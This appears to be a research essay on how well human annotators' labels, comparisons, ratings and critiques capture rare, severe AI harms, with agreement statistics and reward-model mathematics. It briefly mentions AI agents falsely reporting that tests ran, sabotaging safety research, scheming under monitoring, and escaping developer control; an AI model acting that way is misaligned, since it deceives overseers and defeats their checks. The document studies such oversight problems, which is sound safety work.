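# Which Forms of Human Judgment Are Reliable for Dangerous AI Behavior

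## Four forms of judgment and what makes dangerous behavior hard to judge

Companies that build AI systems depend on people to find out how those systems behave. A person reads a chatbot's reply, or the log of what an AI agent did on a computer, and records a verdict on it. Someone who does this under a set of instructions is called an annotator. Developers count the verdicts to measure how often a system misbehaves. They also use them to train other models to judge behavior, because those models can review more than any human workforce could.

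Much annotation concerns everyday faults such as rudeness or a wrong date. It is less clear how far we can trust human judgments of catastrophe-relevant properties, meaning features of an AI system's behavior that bear on whether it could cause very severe harm. SB 53, California's law on the most powerful models, gives examples. The Future of Privacy Forum's guide to the law, *California’s SB 53*, lists expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human intervention, and escape from the control of the developer or user. The legal text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) sets the threshold for harm at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage.

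### The four forms

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how two OpenAI models answered a borderline question. The user asks what current, battery and wiring would reliably ignite a small amount of a pyrotechnic compound from a distance. Fireworks crews need this information, but someone building a bomb might need it too. The older model, o3, answered in full, with component values. GPT-5 withheld the numbers, pointed to the safety standards for professional displays and offered to draft a checklist for dealing with suppliers.

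An annotator who thinks o3 went too far can record that in four ways. With a binary safety label, the annotator judges o3's reply alone and marks it unsafe. In a preference comparison, the annotator picks GPT-5's reply as the safer of the two, though an annotator told to pick the more helpful reply might well choose o3's. With a scalar rating, the annotator scores o3's reply on a fixed scale, perhaps giving it a 1 where 0 means unsafe and 3 means safe. In a written critique, the annotator explains what is wrong and why, for example that the reply gives exact component values to someone who has given no sign of training or a permit, when general advice on electrical safety would have been enough for a hobbyist.

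A label does not record how bad a reply is. A rating does, but it does not explain why. A critique gives the reason, but someone has to read it before it can be used. A comparison only ranks two replies against each other, so it cannot show whether either was acceptable.

Results from Yuan and colleagues show such a loss. Three to five outside reviewers compared a pair of replies to each of 2,000 user prompts. They rated the safety of each reply from 0 to 3, chose the more helpful reply, and chose the one that better balanced help and caution. OpenAI then grouped the safety ratings into two categories, counting 2 and 3 as safe. By that measure, GPT-5's replies were safe 90% of the time and o3's 85%, a modest gain. On the full scale, the share of replies rated 0 was half as large for GPT-5 as for o3. Anyone worried about severe harm would want that second comparison, and yes-or-no labels could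 not have produced it. However, the reviewers had not seen OpenAI's content policy, so both results measure how dangerous the replies looked by the reviewers' own standards.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists corrections, advice on what to do next and implicit signals as ways to teach a model, as well as the four forms above. Its "binary critique" is a yes-or-no label, not a written critique. Comparisons have become so dominant in training language models that many people treat learning from human feedback and learning from human preferences as the same thing, as Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) note in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. They consider the comparison a very limited way for people to express what they know.

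Developers train safety classifiers on examples labeled by annotators, so that the classifiers can flag unsafe inputs, outputs or actions that no person has looked at. They also train reward models to predict annotators' judgments as a score, then use that score to train the chatbot. An annotator's error can therefore affect millions of conversations that the annotator never saw.

### Rare, severe, hard to assess

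The terms for annotators' errors come from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise. An annotator who passes an unsafe item makes a miss, and one who flags a safe item raises a false alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) applies both terms to automatic monitors of AI systems. The miss rate is the share of unsafe items that are passed, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe items that are flagged.

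Good performance in such a task depends on how often the target occurs, how good or bad each kind of outcome is, and how much targets and non-targets look alike (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015, *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*). All three factors make dangerous AI behavior hard to judge.

The frequency of dangerous behavior is hard to judge from a small test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that safety tests usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If a model gives real help with a weapon once in 100,000 replies, a test of 1,000 replies will contain no such case about 99 times out of 100, but a billion replies will contain about 10,000. Even a question that the annotator has seen the model refuse may be dangerous, because the model can answer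 it differently on another try. Jones and colleagues found many questions with a nonzero chance, below 1%, of producing the harmful output.

There are no real examples of the most extreme behavior to judge. The technology news site IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI ran a monitor over tens of millions of its own coding agents' sessions for five months. About 1,000 sessions set off alerts of moderate severity, and many of those came from staff who were deliberately provoking the system. None reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming, so annotators must learn to recognize that level from invented examples.

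Long runs of harmless items may dull a checker's attention, but rarity can also make most flags wrong even when attention holds. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and compares the search for them to screening for a rare disease. At that prevalence (the share of items that truly belong to the category), a million messages contain 100 real cases. A checker who catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce 99 correct flags and 9,999 wrong ones.

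Severity is how much harm an error does. Jones and colleagues observe that a single failure can be catastrophic when the stakes are high. Accuracy doesn't reflect this, because it counts a miss and a false alarm as one mistake each. If one reply in 1,000 is unsafe, an annotator who passes every reply is 99.9% accurate, while one who flags every reply is 0.1% accurate. But if a false alarm does one unit of damage and a miss does 5,000, the first annotator's errors do 5,000 units of damage and the second's do 999.

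Lynn and colleagues give a general formula for the expected value of a decision threshold, and a simple version of it is enough here. Let *p* be the probability that an item is unsafe, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm, with correct verdicts costing nothing. Flagging is the better choice when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which is to say when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss is 5,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 0.02%. An annotator who flags whatever seems more likely unsafe than safe is using a threshold of 50%, which is correct only if the two errors are equally bad. Developers could write a lower threshold into the instructions, but it is doubtful that annotators would follow it. According to Lynn and colleagues, people in laboratory detection tasks do not easily adapt to the payoffs that the experimenter sets. And unless annotators get better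 at telling safe from unsafe, reducing misses will increase false alarms.

That ability fails when behavior is hard to assess. The annotator may lack knowledge. Someone with no background in electronics cannot tell whether o3's component values would work, and so cannot tell a dangerous reply from a useless one. The annotator may also lack time, as when an agent's log runs to thousands of lines, or lack access to the decisive evidence. An agent's false report that it ran all the tests can match a true one word for word. Moving the threshold does not help in such cases, because it only exchanges one kind of error for the other. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors told to expect sabotage in half of the cases flagged little more than half of the sabotaged transcripts and about a third of the honest ones.

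These difficulties do not always occur together. A reply that urges a desperate user toward suicide is rare and terrible, but most readers would recognize it. A subtle bug in research code is hard to spot but fairly common, and it usually does little damage. Help with a biological weapon can be rare, severe and hard to assess at once. Yuan and colleagues remark that answers to seemingly innocent biology questions can contain highly dangerous detail. The harm depends on how specific and usable the answer is, which a layperson is poorly placed to judge.

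### Agreeing, being right, and teaching a model

Discussions of annotation quality often confuse three questions: whether annotators agree with one another, whether they are right, and whether a model can learn the intended concept from their labels.

Agreement is the easiest to measure, since it takes only two people and one set of items. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, note that it can expose unclear guidelines or categories that people apply inconsistently, but that it does not by itself prove the annotations valid. Checking whether annotators are right requires a standard from outside the group, such as a laboratory result or a fault that the experimenter planted. The usual substitute is an expert panel, but experts disagree too. OpenAI reports that the clinicians who reviewed ChatGPT's replies to people in mental distress agreed on whether a reply was desirable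 in 71% to 77% of cases. Menzner and Leidner add that some disagreement reflects real differences of interpretation and should not be counted as error. That seems true of disagreement about how to comfort a frightened person, but it is much less plausible when people disagree about whether a recipe for a toxin works.

A second opinion helps more with random errors than with systematic ones. Errors in human verdicts, called label noise, can be random, as when a tired annotator clicks the wrong button or skims past a line. If three annotators each miss 20% of unsafe items, independently of one another, their majority vote will miss only about 10%, and a majority vote of five will miss about 6%. Extra annotators don't correct a systematic error if they all share it. If a reply looks harmless to anyone without a chemistry degree, five annotators without one will all pass it, and the agreement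 statistics will look excellent. High agreement on a hard item may therefore mean that the annotators are all right or that they have all made the same mistake.

A model can also learn the wrong lesson from correct verdicts. When Yuan and colleagues asked o3 the pyrotechnics question again in slightly more pointed words, it refused outright, although the information requested was the same and just as dangerous. OpenAI had trained o3 to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent, and o3 seems to have become sensitive to suspicious phrasing. One pair of prompts is thin evidence about a whole training method, but it shows how every label in a training set could be defensible and the model could still fail to learn what makes an answer dangerous, because the labels judged requests rather than answers.

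### Kappa, and why 99% agreement can mean little

Annotators who flag items at random will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the usual correction for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed share of items on which two annotators agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one flags an item. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

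Suppose two annotators review the same 1,000 items. Each flags 10 as unsafe, with 5 items flagged by both. They agree on those 5 and on the 985 that neither flagged, so Pₒ is 990 out of 1,000, or 99%. By chance, both would flag an item with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and both would pass it with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, so Pₑ is 98.02%. Kappa is (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about 0.49. The annotators' agreement is about one percentage point higher than expected if each had flagged 10 items at random.

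The same 99% agreement can occur with almost any kappa. The table also includes positive agreement, which is twice the number of items both annotators flagged, divided by the total number of flags they raised. This measure leaves out the items neither annotator flagged.

| Two annotators, 1,000 items | Raw agreement | Kappa | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each flags 10, and they share 5 | 99% | 0.49 | 50% |
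| One flags 10, the other flags none | 99% | 0 | 0% |
| Each flags 500, and they share 495 | 99% | 0.98 | 99% |

Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, found this pattern in a real examination. Two veterinary eye specialists judged whether the left eyes of 60 dogs were sound enough for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but kappa was 0.18 because nearly all the dogs passed. When the researchers kept the seven disagreements but rearranged the data so that passes and failures were about equally common, kappa rose to 0.77. In the original data, the specialists' agreement was 94% on passes and 22% on failures, the verdicts that would keep a dog from breeding.

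Some statisticians consider kappa defective when one category dominates, and prefer coefficients that stay high in that situation. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which tracks AI harms through social media commentary, reports both kappa and one such alternative, Gwet's AC1. Kappa fell to 0.000 on some subsets where one annotator gave the dominant answer every time, while AC1 was strong throughout. Others think a low kappa in such cases reflects a real problem. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) cites Kraemer and colleagues, who hold that high reliability of any kind is very difficult to achieve when the items are nearly all alike.

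For rare dangers the second view looks better. Menzner and Leidner point out that AC1 can be positive even when annotators decide independently at random, so long as both favor the same answer. AC1 would be 0.99 in the example above and about 0.98 for the two people with their eyes shut. Because it barely separates careful readers from people who are not reading, it is of little use for finding out whether anyone can recognize a weapon recipe. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance and reporting it with the raw agreement and the prevalence of each label, though they do not declare any one coefficient correct. They also advise readers to look at positive and negative agreement.

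Agreement coefficients don't measure whether the annotators flagged the right items. If 40 of the 1,000 items were unsafe, each annotator missed at least 30 of them, but kappa is still 0.49.

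## What each form of judgment can express in principle

An annotator who understands an output perfectly may still be unable to report everything they understand, because the form of judgment limits what they can express. We can calculate how much each form leaves out with simple mathematics, before collecting any data.

### Comparisons have no zero point

Developers who train a reward model on comparisons usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In this model every output has a hidden score, *r*, and the chance that an annotator prefers output A to output B depends only on the gap between their scores:

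P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) compares this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' Elo points estimates the chance that one beats the other. In training, the developer works backwards from a record of choices, adjusting the reward model until its scores make those choices as probable as possible.

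Adding the same constant *c* to every score changes no prediction, because the gap (r_A + c) − (r_B + c) is still r_A − r_B. If annotators prefer A to B 88% of the time, scores of 3 and 1 fit that record, and so do scores of −7 and −9. A developer who shows users anything that scores above 0 would show both outputs under the first pair of scores and neither under the second. A and B could be a good answer and a mediocre one, or a vague bomb recipe and a precise one, and more comparisons between the two would not distinguish these cases.

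Annotators of chatbot data normally compare replies to the same prompt, so the constant added to the scores can differ from prompt to prompt. A reward model may give a 2 to both a reply about cooking and a reply about nerve agents, even though no annotator compared the two. How scores line up across prompts depends on how the network happens to generalize.

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the scores are for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test: a source of data is good enough for a purpose if every set of scores that fits the data leads to the same result. Comparisons pass this test for picking the better of two replies, because the constant cancels, but fail it for deciding whether to show either reply. Theorists often remove the ambiguity by convention. *Learning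 Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) requires the scores for each prompt to add up to zero, which is harmless when the aim is to find the best response. But if the only two responses were both working recipes for a nerve agent, the preferred one would still get a positive score.

The missing zero is a problem for best-of-N sampling, a common technique in which a system generates N responses and shows the user the one that the reward model scores highest. On a hard prompt, even the highest-scoring response may be bad. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) found that, in experiments on the sentiment of film reviews, the number of unacceptable responses getting through more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32.

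### Large gaps look alike

The Bradley–Terry curve also flattens at both ends. With a gap of 5, annotators choose the better output 99.3% of the time. With a gap of 50, they would choose the worse one about twice in 10²² choices. Real people err far more often, however obvious the right answer is. For this reason, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, though *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that the earlier work did not explain the figure. The table makes a milder assumption, that annotators reverse 3% of their choices by mistake.

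| True score gap | Better output chosen, no mistakes | Better output chosen, 3% reversed | Gap that a plain reward model would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 71.7% | 0.93 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 96.4% | 3.28 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 97.0% | 3.47 |
| 50 | practically 100% | 97.0% | 3.48 |

Suppose one output is harmless and the other harmful, with a true reward gap of 5 if the harm is mild and 50 if it is catastrophic. Once mistaken verdicts are included, the harmless output is preferred 96.4% of the time in the mild case and 97.0% in the catastrophic case, so the reward model learns gaps of 3.28 and 3.48. Telling those two rates apart with ordinary statistical confidence would take more than 12,000 verdicts on each pair. Real preference datasets typically contain one verdict per pair, according to *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025).

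In theory, a developer who knows the share of reversed choices can undo the distortion. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the correction but treats the share as a setting to tune, because nobody can observe it. At the flat end of the curve, the corrected gap is extremely sensitive to that setting. If the true share is 3% and the developer assumes 2.9%, a true gap of 50 comes out as 6.8.

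Even in a perfect record of choices, how often people prefer one reply to another measures how easily they see the difference, not how much it matters. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, the worse reply in one pair has an obvious spelling error, and the worse reply in another pair contains dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the better reply in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large. The model can also miss a large difference, which is at least as worrying. If only one of two weapon recipes works and annotators cannot tell which, they will split evenly and the model will put the gap at zero.

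Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method using only comparisons can always find the model its developer would most want. If two models differ on two prompts and each is better on one, two developers can agree about which reply is better on each prompt but want different models because they disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparison data are identical, so any method must pick the same model for both developers, and it will be the wrong model for one of them. For example, a developer who cares a hundred times more about a lethal dosing error than about style cannot express that difference by choosing the better reply to each prompt.

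Scores near the flat ends are also unstable. Under the Bradley–Terry model, how often people prefer A to C and C to B determines how often they should prefer A to B. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives an example in which people prefer A to C 99% of the time and C to B 2% of the time. Two training runs learn slightly wrong values for the first figure, 99.99% and 98.01%. By the formula, the first run predicts that people prefer A to B 99.5% of the time (the paper prints 96%), and the second predicts an even split. Comparisons between a harmless output and a dangerous one tend to be this lopsided, so a developer who ranks two dangerous outputs by comparing each with a harmless one relies on the least stable part of the model.

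### Putting the threshold back

One repair is to include a reference whose acceptability the annotators already know. Rho and Lee let annotators reject every response on offer. They treat rejection as one more option and fix its score at 0. A response's score is then

R = log(share who choose the response) − log(share who reject them all).

If 60% of annotators choose response A, 10% choose B and 30% reject both, A scores 0.69 and B scores −1.10. The scores can no longer all shift by the same constant, because adding 5 to each would predict far fewer rejections than occurred. With a threshold set on this scale, their system let through 70% fewer unacceptable responses than ordinary best-of-N sampling. HelpSteer2-Preference, an earlier dataset, included a similar verdict, "Neither response is valid", but used it only to decide which examples to throw out.

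For dangerous behavior, the cutoff score should be well above 0. Rho and Lee convert the score into a probability that the response is acceptable, and a score of 0 means 50%. The 0.02% threshold for a miss 5,000 times as bad as a false alarm corresponds to a score of about 8.5, where the curve is so flat that a few careless clicks decide the result. The instructions also have to ask specifically about safety, because annotators who may reject a response for any reason will reject useless ones along with dangerous ones.

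Another fix is to ask how strong the preference is. Whitfill and Slocum had five people make more than 25,000 judgments of how much they would pay to replace one reply with another, which took roughly 6 to 10% longer than a plain choice. When the worse reply to a question about data structures was a bare error message, replacing it was valued at 6.34. When both replies explained the term "nuclear family" accurately but one was more formal, the value was 0.13. A plain choice would have recorded one win in each case. In a small test, annotators also chose between two models that differed on only three prompts. Training on the stated amounts favored the model they preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on plain choices.

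Payments measure how much better people consider one reply than another, but not how good or bad either reply is on its own. They yield a threshold only if one of the replies is a fixed reference. If that reference is a plain refusal that everyone considers safe, the developer can set the limit as the amount people would pay to get the refusal instead. Such amounts would probably not stay meaningful for extremely dangerous replies. The payments were hypothetical, none of the quoted examples comes near a catastrophe, and an annotator with a fixed budget cannot offer more than that budget, however dangerous the reply.

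The third repair pairs comparisons with binary safety labels. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had annotators label each reply to a prompt as safe or unsafe, and then rank the replies separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. From the harmlessness data they trained a "cost model", which gives more harmful replies a higher cost *C*. For each pair, training tries to minimize

−log σ(C_worse − C_better) − log σ(s_worse · C_worse) − log σ(s_better · C_better)

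where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the Bradley–Terry curve, and *s* is +1 for a reply that annotators labeled harmful and −1 for one they labeled harmless. The first term is an ordinary comparison. The other two penalize the model when a harmful reply has a negative cost or a harmless one has a positive cost.

Suppose annotators labeled both replies harmful and the model gives them costs of 3 and 1. The comparison term is 0.13 and the two label terms add up to 0.36. Subtracting 5 from both costs leaves the comparison term at 0.13 but raises the sum of the label terms to about 6.1, so training pushes the costs back above zero. Dai and colleagues interpret each label as a comparison with an imaginary reply that is exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, with a cost of 0. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the same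 interpretation and counts a reply as safe if and only if its cost is at most 0.

The comparisons still added something that labels alone did not. When Dai and colleagues used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, training made the chatbot harmless much less efficiently, as judged by GPT-4. Their cost model for all three rounds of training matched annotators' safety labels 85.8% of the time and their harmlessness rankings 70.4% of the time.

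The repaired model has a threshold but still no reliable scale of severity. Once a harmful reply has a cost of 5, the label term is nearly zero and barely pushes the cost toward 50. Dai and colleagues wanted every reply to have a cost of at most 0, but found that hard to enforce, so they limited the average cost instead, with an adjustable margin. Without a margin, nine replies at −5 would offset one at 40. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticizes the method for giving no formal guarantee that the trained model will satisfy the limit.

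### Ratings have a zero point and a ceiling

A scalar rating can express both how harmful a reply is and whether it crosses a threshold. If the instructions define 3 on a five-point scale as the lowest unacceptable level, a developer can tell from the rating whether the annotator judged the reply unacceptable. This works only if annotators use the scale the same way. If one annotator gives a 5 to anything alarming and another saves it for the worst thing they can imagine, the same reply might get a 5 from the first and a 3 from the second. A person's standards can also drift during a long session. Comparisons avoid this problem because a strict annotator and a lenient one will make the same choice if they agree about which reply is worse.

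Statisticians often correct for annotators' personal rating habits by subtracting each annotator's average rating, but this can introduce errors when the dangers are rare. If an annotator's batch happens to contain several weapon recipes, their average will be high because the batch was worse, and subtracting it will remove that real difference as if it came from the annotator's harshness.

The ceiling is harder to correct, because differences above it never enter the data. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for popular content, where the best items all get the maximum score and a recommender system cannot tell them apart. Ratings of the most harmful outputs have the same problem. On a harm scale from 1 to 5, instructions that could get one person badly hurt may already deserve a 5, which leaves no higher rating for instructions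 that could kill thousands. Two AI systems can then have the same average rating and the same number of 5s, even though one is far more dangerous.

A scale from 0 to 100 allows finer distinctions, but if 60 stands for one death, 100 cannot proportionally represent a million. Whitfill and Slocum similarly object to ordinary rating scales because a 5 does not mean five times as much as a 1. A developer could define each step as ten times the harm of the step below, so that seven steps go from one victim to ten million. The annotator would then have to forecast the number of victims, which few people can do well.

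Fageot and colleagues propose using ratings and comparisons together. Their model treats a rating as a comparison with a hypothetical item at the neutral point of the scale, and estimates that point from the data, so both kinds of judgment inform the same set of scores. In tests on artificial data with known scores and a fixed budget, the combination beat either form alone when the order of the top items mattered most and the system directed its comparisons at those items. Searching for dangerous outputs seems to fit those conditions, since ratings could quickly remove the many harmless outputs and comparisons could then rank those that received the highest rating.

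### Labels put the threshold in the instructions

A binary safety label has an unambiguous zero point, set by the instructions rather than the annotator. Dai and colleagues counted a reply as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. Under that rule, a mild insult and a working nerve agent recipe can both be labeled unsafe. A rule that reserved "unsafe" for severe harm would separate those two but give the insult the same label as a harmless reply.

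Collecting only safety labels instead of ratings is hard to reverse. A developer who has ratings can move the cutoff from 3 to 4 and recount. If a developer has only labels and decides that the policy was too strict, annotators must review the unsafe items again, because the data doesn't distinguish borderline cases from terrible ones. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a follow-up dataset to Safe RLHF, like its predecessor stores harmlessness comparisons beside the safety labels, which at least preserves an order among the unsafe replies to the same prompt.

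Collecting more safe-or-unsafe labels on each reply does not show how severe the harm could be. If 60 of 100 annotators call a reply unsafe, the developer learns that it is borderline or hard to interpret. If all 100 do, the reply is clearly unsafe, but the developer does not learn how unsafe. Asking several yes-or-no questions works better. An annotator could answer whether the reply might injure anyone, whether it might kill someone, and whether it might kill more than 50 people, which is close to the threshold in California's law. Together the answers form a four-point rating with every step defined, although the top step still has no upper limit.

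### Critiques carry reasons

The critique of o3's pyrotechnics reply identified the exact component values as the problem. A label on the same reply would not specify whether the problem was those values, the topic or the tone, so a safety classifier might infer the wrong one.

A reason can also apply to outputs the annotator never saw. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines a related form, descriptive feedback, as a judgment that situations and actions with certain features are good or bad. Metz and colleagues tested six forms of feedback in ten simulated tasks, mostly robot movement and driving, and descriptions generally gave the best results. But the descriptions came from a program rather than a human. The program grouped similar situations and assigned each group its average true reward, which skips the hardest part of using a critique.

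A reward model needs a number, so a person or a language model has to interpret each written critique and turn it into a rating, a label, a ranking or a rule, each of which brings back its own limits. "Too specific" could mean that the whole reply should be deleted or only one line, and that such detail is always unacceptable or only for this user. Whoever or whatever interprets the critique can introduce errors that the annotator did not make. Critiques also have no built-in scale. As with ratings, one annotator may call something a "serious problem" that another would call a "minor concern", unless the instructions ask for an estimate of the harm.

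### When comparing beats scoring

Comparisons contain less information than ratings, but people may make them more accurately. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) asked when the gain in accuracy is worth the loss of information.

Scores can always be sorted to produce comparisons, but comparing things directly can be more accurate. Shah and colleagues ran seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, with 100 people in each. They randomly assigned each person to give numbers or to compare pairs, then converted the numbers into comparisons. Direct comparisons had fewer errors in all five tasks with known answers. The error rates for direct comparisons and converted scores were 6% and 18% for the areas of circles, 17% and 46% for distances between cities, and 40% and 46% for counts of spelling mistakes. People evidently do not compare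 two things by scoring each one and subtracting. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a later and fuller version of the paper, explains that the argument that direct comparisons can never be more accurate wrongly assumes that both kinds of judgment have the same random fluctuation.

Comparing was also faster in every task, whereas Fageot and colleagues describe comparisons as more demanding. Both may be true, since people can compare two circles at a glance, but comparing two long replies about chemistry requires twice as much reading as judging one.

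For the theory, Shah and colleagues suppose that each of *d* items has a true quality. A score is that quality plus a random error with standard deviation σ_c. A comparison reports which of two items is better, after a random error with standard deviation σ_o has been added to the difference. Annotators make *n* judgments in all. With the best method of estimation, and in the worst case, the average squared error per item is

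- for scores, exactly d·σ_c² / n;
- for comparisons, between 0.0008·κ·d·σ_o² / n and (5/κ²)·d·σ_o² / n.

Here κ = Φ(2B/σ_o) · (1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and B is a known limit on how far any item's quality lies from the average. Both errors shrink in proportion to d/n, so which form is better depends on the noise and on how widely the items vary, not on how many judgments are collected.

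The bounds are too loose to identify the noise ratio at which scores and comparisons do equally well. If *B* is half of σ_o, comparisons are certain to do better only when scores are about 17 times as noisy, and scores are certain to do better only when their noise is about a hundredth of that in comparisons. Shah and colleagues therefore advise trying both forms on a few items with known answers. Saturation also weakens the upper bound by shrinking κ. If *B* is twice σ_o, κ falls to about 0.00003 and the upper bound becomes useless, so the theorem guarantees little for comparisons among items that range from rude to catastrophic.

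In a further test, the researchers estimated true values from the answers of five people at a time. Comparisons had about half the squared error of scores for city distances (0.168 against 0.330) and a smaller advantage for the pitch of piano notes. For spelling mistakes, where the two forms had been similarly noisy, scores had slightly less error (0.350 against 0.358). But before measuring the error, the researchers rescaled every set of estimates to run from −1 to 1, as the true values did. This supplied the zero point and the scale that comparisons lack. A developer judging harm would have to know the true severity of the mildest and the worst outputs to do the same.

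The theorem also assumes that annotators compare every pair equally often. 1,000 outputs form 499,500 pairs, and a single dangerous output appears in only 999 of them. Other sampling plans are possible, but unless a chain of comparisons links all the outputs, their scores have no common scale. Comparisons made only within prompts don't link outputs from different prompts.

The theorem's assumptions about errors matter most for dangerous behavior. It assumes that errors are independent, average out to zero, and have a known typical size that is the same for every item. Personal habits in using a scale violate these assumptions, so the theorem probably makes scores look better than they are. Shared ignorance violates them for both scores and comparisons. If all annotators mistakenly believe that a working recipe would fail, the formulas for both forms will show the error shrinking toward zero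 as more annotators judge it, even though the recipe stays at the harmless end of the scale.

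## How far annotators agree about harm

Whether comparisons or scores work better depends on how noisy annotators are. For judgments of harm, this noise is usually estimated from how often annotators agree, and published figures range from near unanimity to little better than chance. Much of that range comes from differences in the material and the question, so an agreement figure means little without the kind of item, the number of annotators and the form of judgment.

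### Clear cases and borderline cases

Annotators agree closely when the material is clear-cut. For *SIMPLESAFETYTESTS*, Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) wrote 100 prompts that almost any chatbot should refuse, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. They gave the prompts to 15 language models, with and without standing instructions to be careful, and three trained annotators labeled all 3,000 responses as safe or unsafe. The annotators were unanimous on 92% of the responses, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more annotators, was 0.83. About a fifth of the responses were unsafe, and when one annotator called a response unsafe, a second did so roughly 86% of the time.

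Vidgen and colleagues' result shows how well three people can apply one rule to easy cases. The user's purpose was always clear, so the annotators mostly had to check whether the model had gone along with it. Vidgen and colleagues had also revised their guidelines over several rounds to settle edge cases, and they wanted annotators to apply the guidelines rather than their own beliefs.

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, used a more mixed collection. Seven freely downloadable models answered about 6,000 prompts, roughly half of them malicious. Two human annotators then judged whether each of 1,050 replies complied with a malicious intent. They agreed on 92.6% of the replies, but their kappa was 0.66. The study's reported kappa of 0.72 includes a language model as a third annotator.

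One annotator flagged 161 replies as harmful and the other flagged 103. They disagreed on 78, so both flagged 93, the first alone flagged 68, and the second alone flagged only 10. The two probably ranked the replies in much the same way but used different thresholds for harm, since careless clicking would have split the disagreements more evenly. Kappa is 0.66, but it doesn't show which threshold is correct. If the first annotator's is, the second missed 42% of the harmful replies. If the second's is, the first wrongly flagged 7% of the harmless ones.

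Harmful replies were also more common in this sample than in the full collection. The language model flagged 15.5% of the 1,050 replies in the sample, but only 3.7% of all 41,944. If the two annotators had labeled a random sample with the same habits, their kappa would probably have been lower.

Each prompt came labeled as malicious or benign. These labels matched the annotators' judgments of the replies only 57% to 61% of the time, mainly because the models often answered malicious prompts safely. Agreement about prompts is therefore weak evidence of agreement about replies.

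For *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) drew safety rules from AI regulations and policy documents in 13 jurisdictions. To create hard cases, they had language models write requests and replies that either broke a rule or stayed just within it. For the unsafe replies, they disguised forbidden requests as professional inquiries and gave them to a small model that often complied. The safe replies responded to the same requests but steered away from the harm without openly refusing. Ten annotators, shown the relevant rule, judged each item in a sample. Individual verdicts matched the dataset's label 88.1% of the time on simple requests but only 72.6% on the borderline replies.

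Majority voting raised agreement with the labels on those replies to 82.7%. If all the replies had been equally hard and the ten annotators had erred independently, the majority would have matched the label about 89% of the time. The shortfall suggests that most annotators misjudged some replies, or that the labels on those replies were wrong. Five language models produced the labels, and Zhao and colleagues kept only items on which at least four agreed. The 72.6% is therefore how often people agreed with the models' labels, so it is not directly comparable with the kappas above.

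### Which of two replies is less harmful

For the BeaverTails dataset, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had more than 70 crowdworkers judge an early chatbot's answers to provocative questions. An average of 3.3 people labeled each answer safe or unsafe, and the workers also ranked answers to the same question by harmlessness. They agreed on 81.7% of the safety labels but only 60.9% of the harmlessness comparisons. Chance agreement is about 50% for both, since slightly more than half of the answers were unsafe. If the rates describe pairs of annotators, they correspond to kappas of about 0.63 and 0.22.

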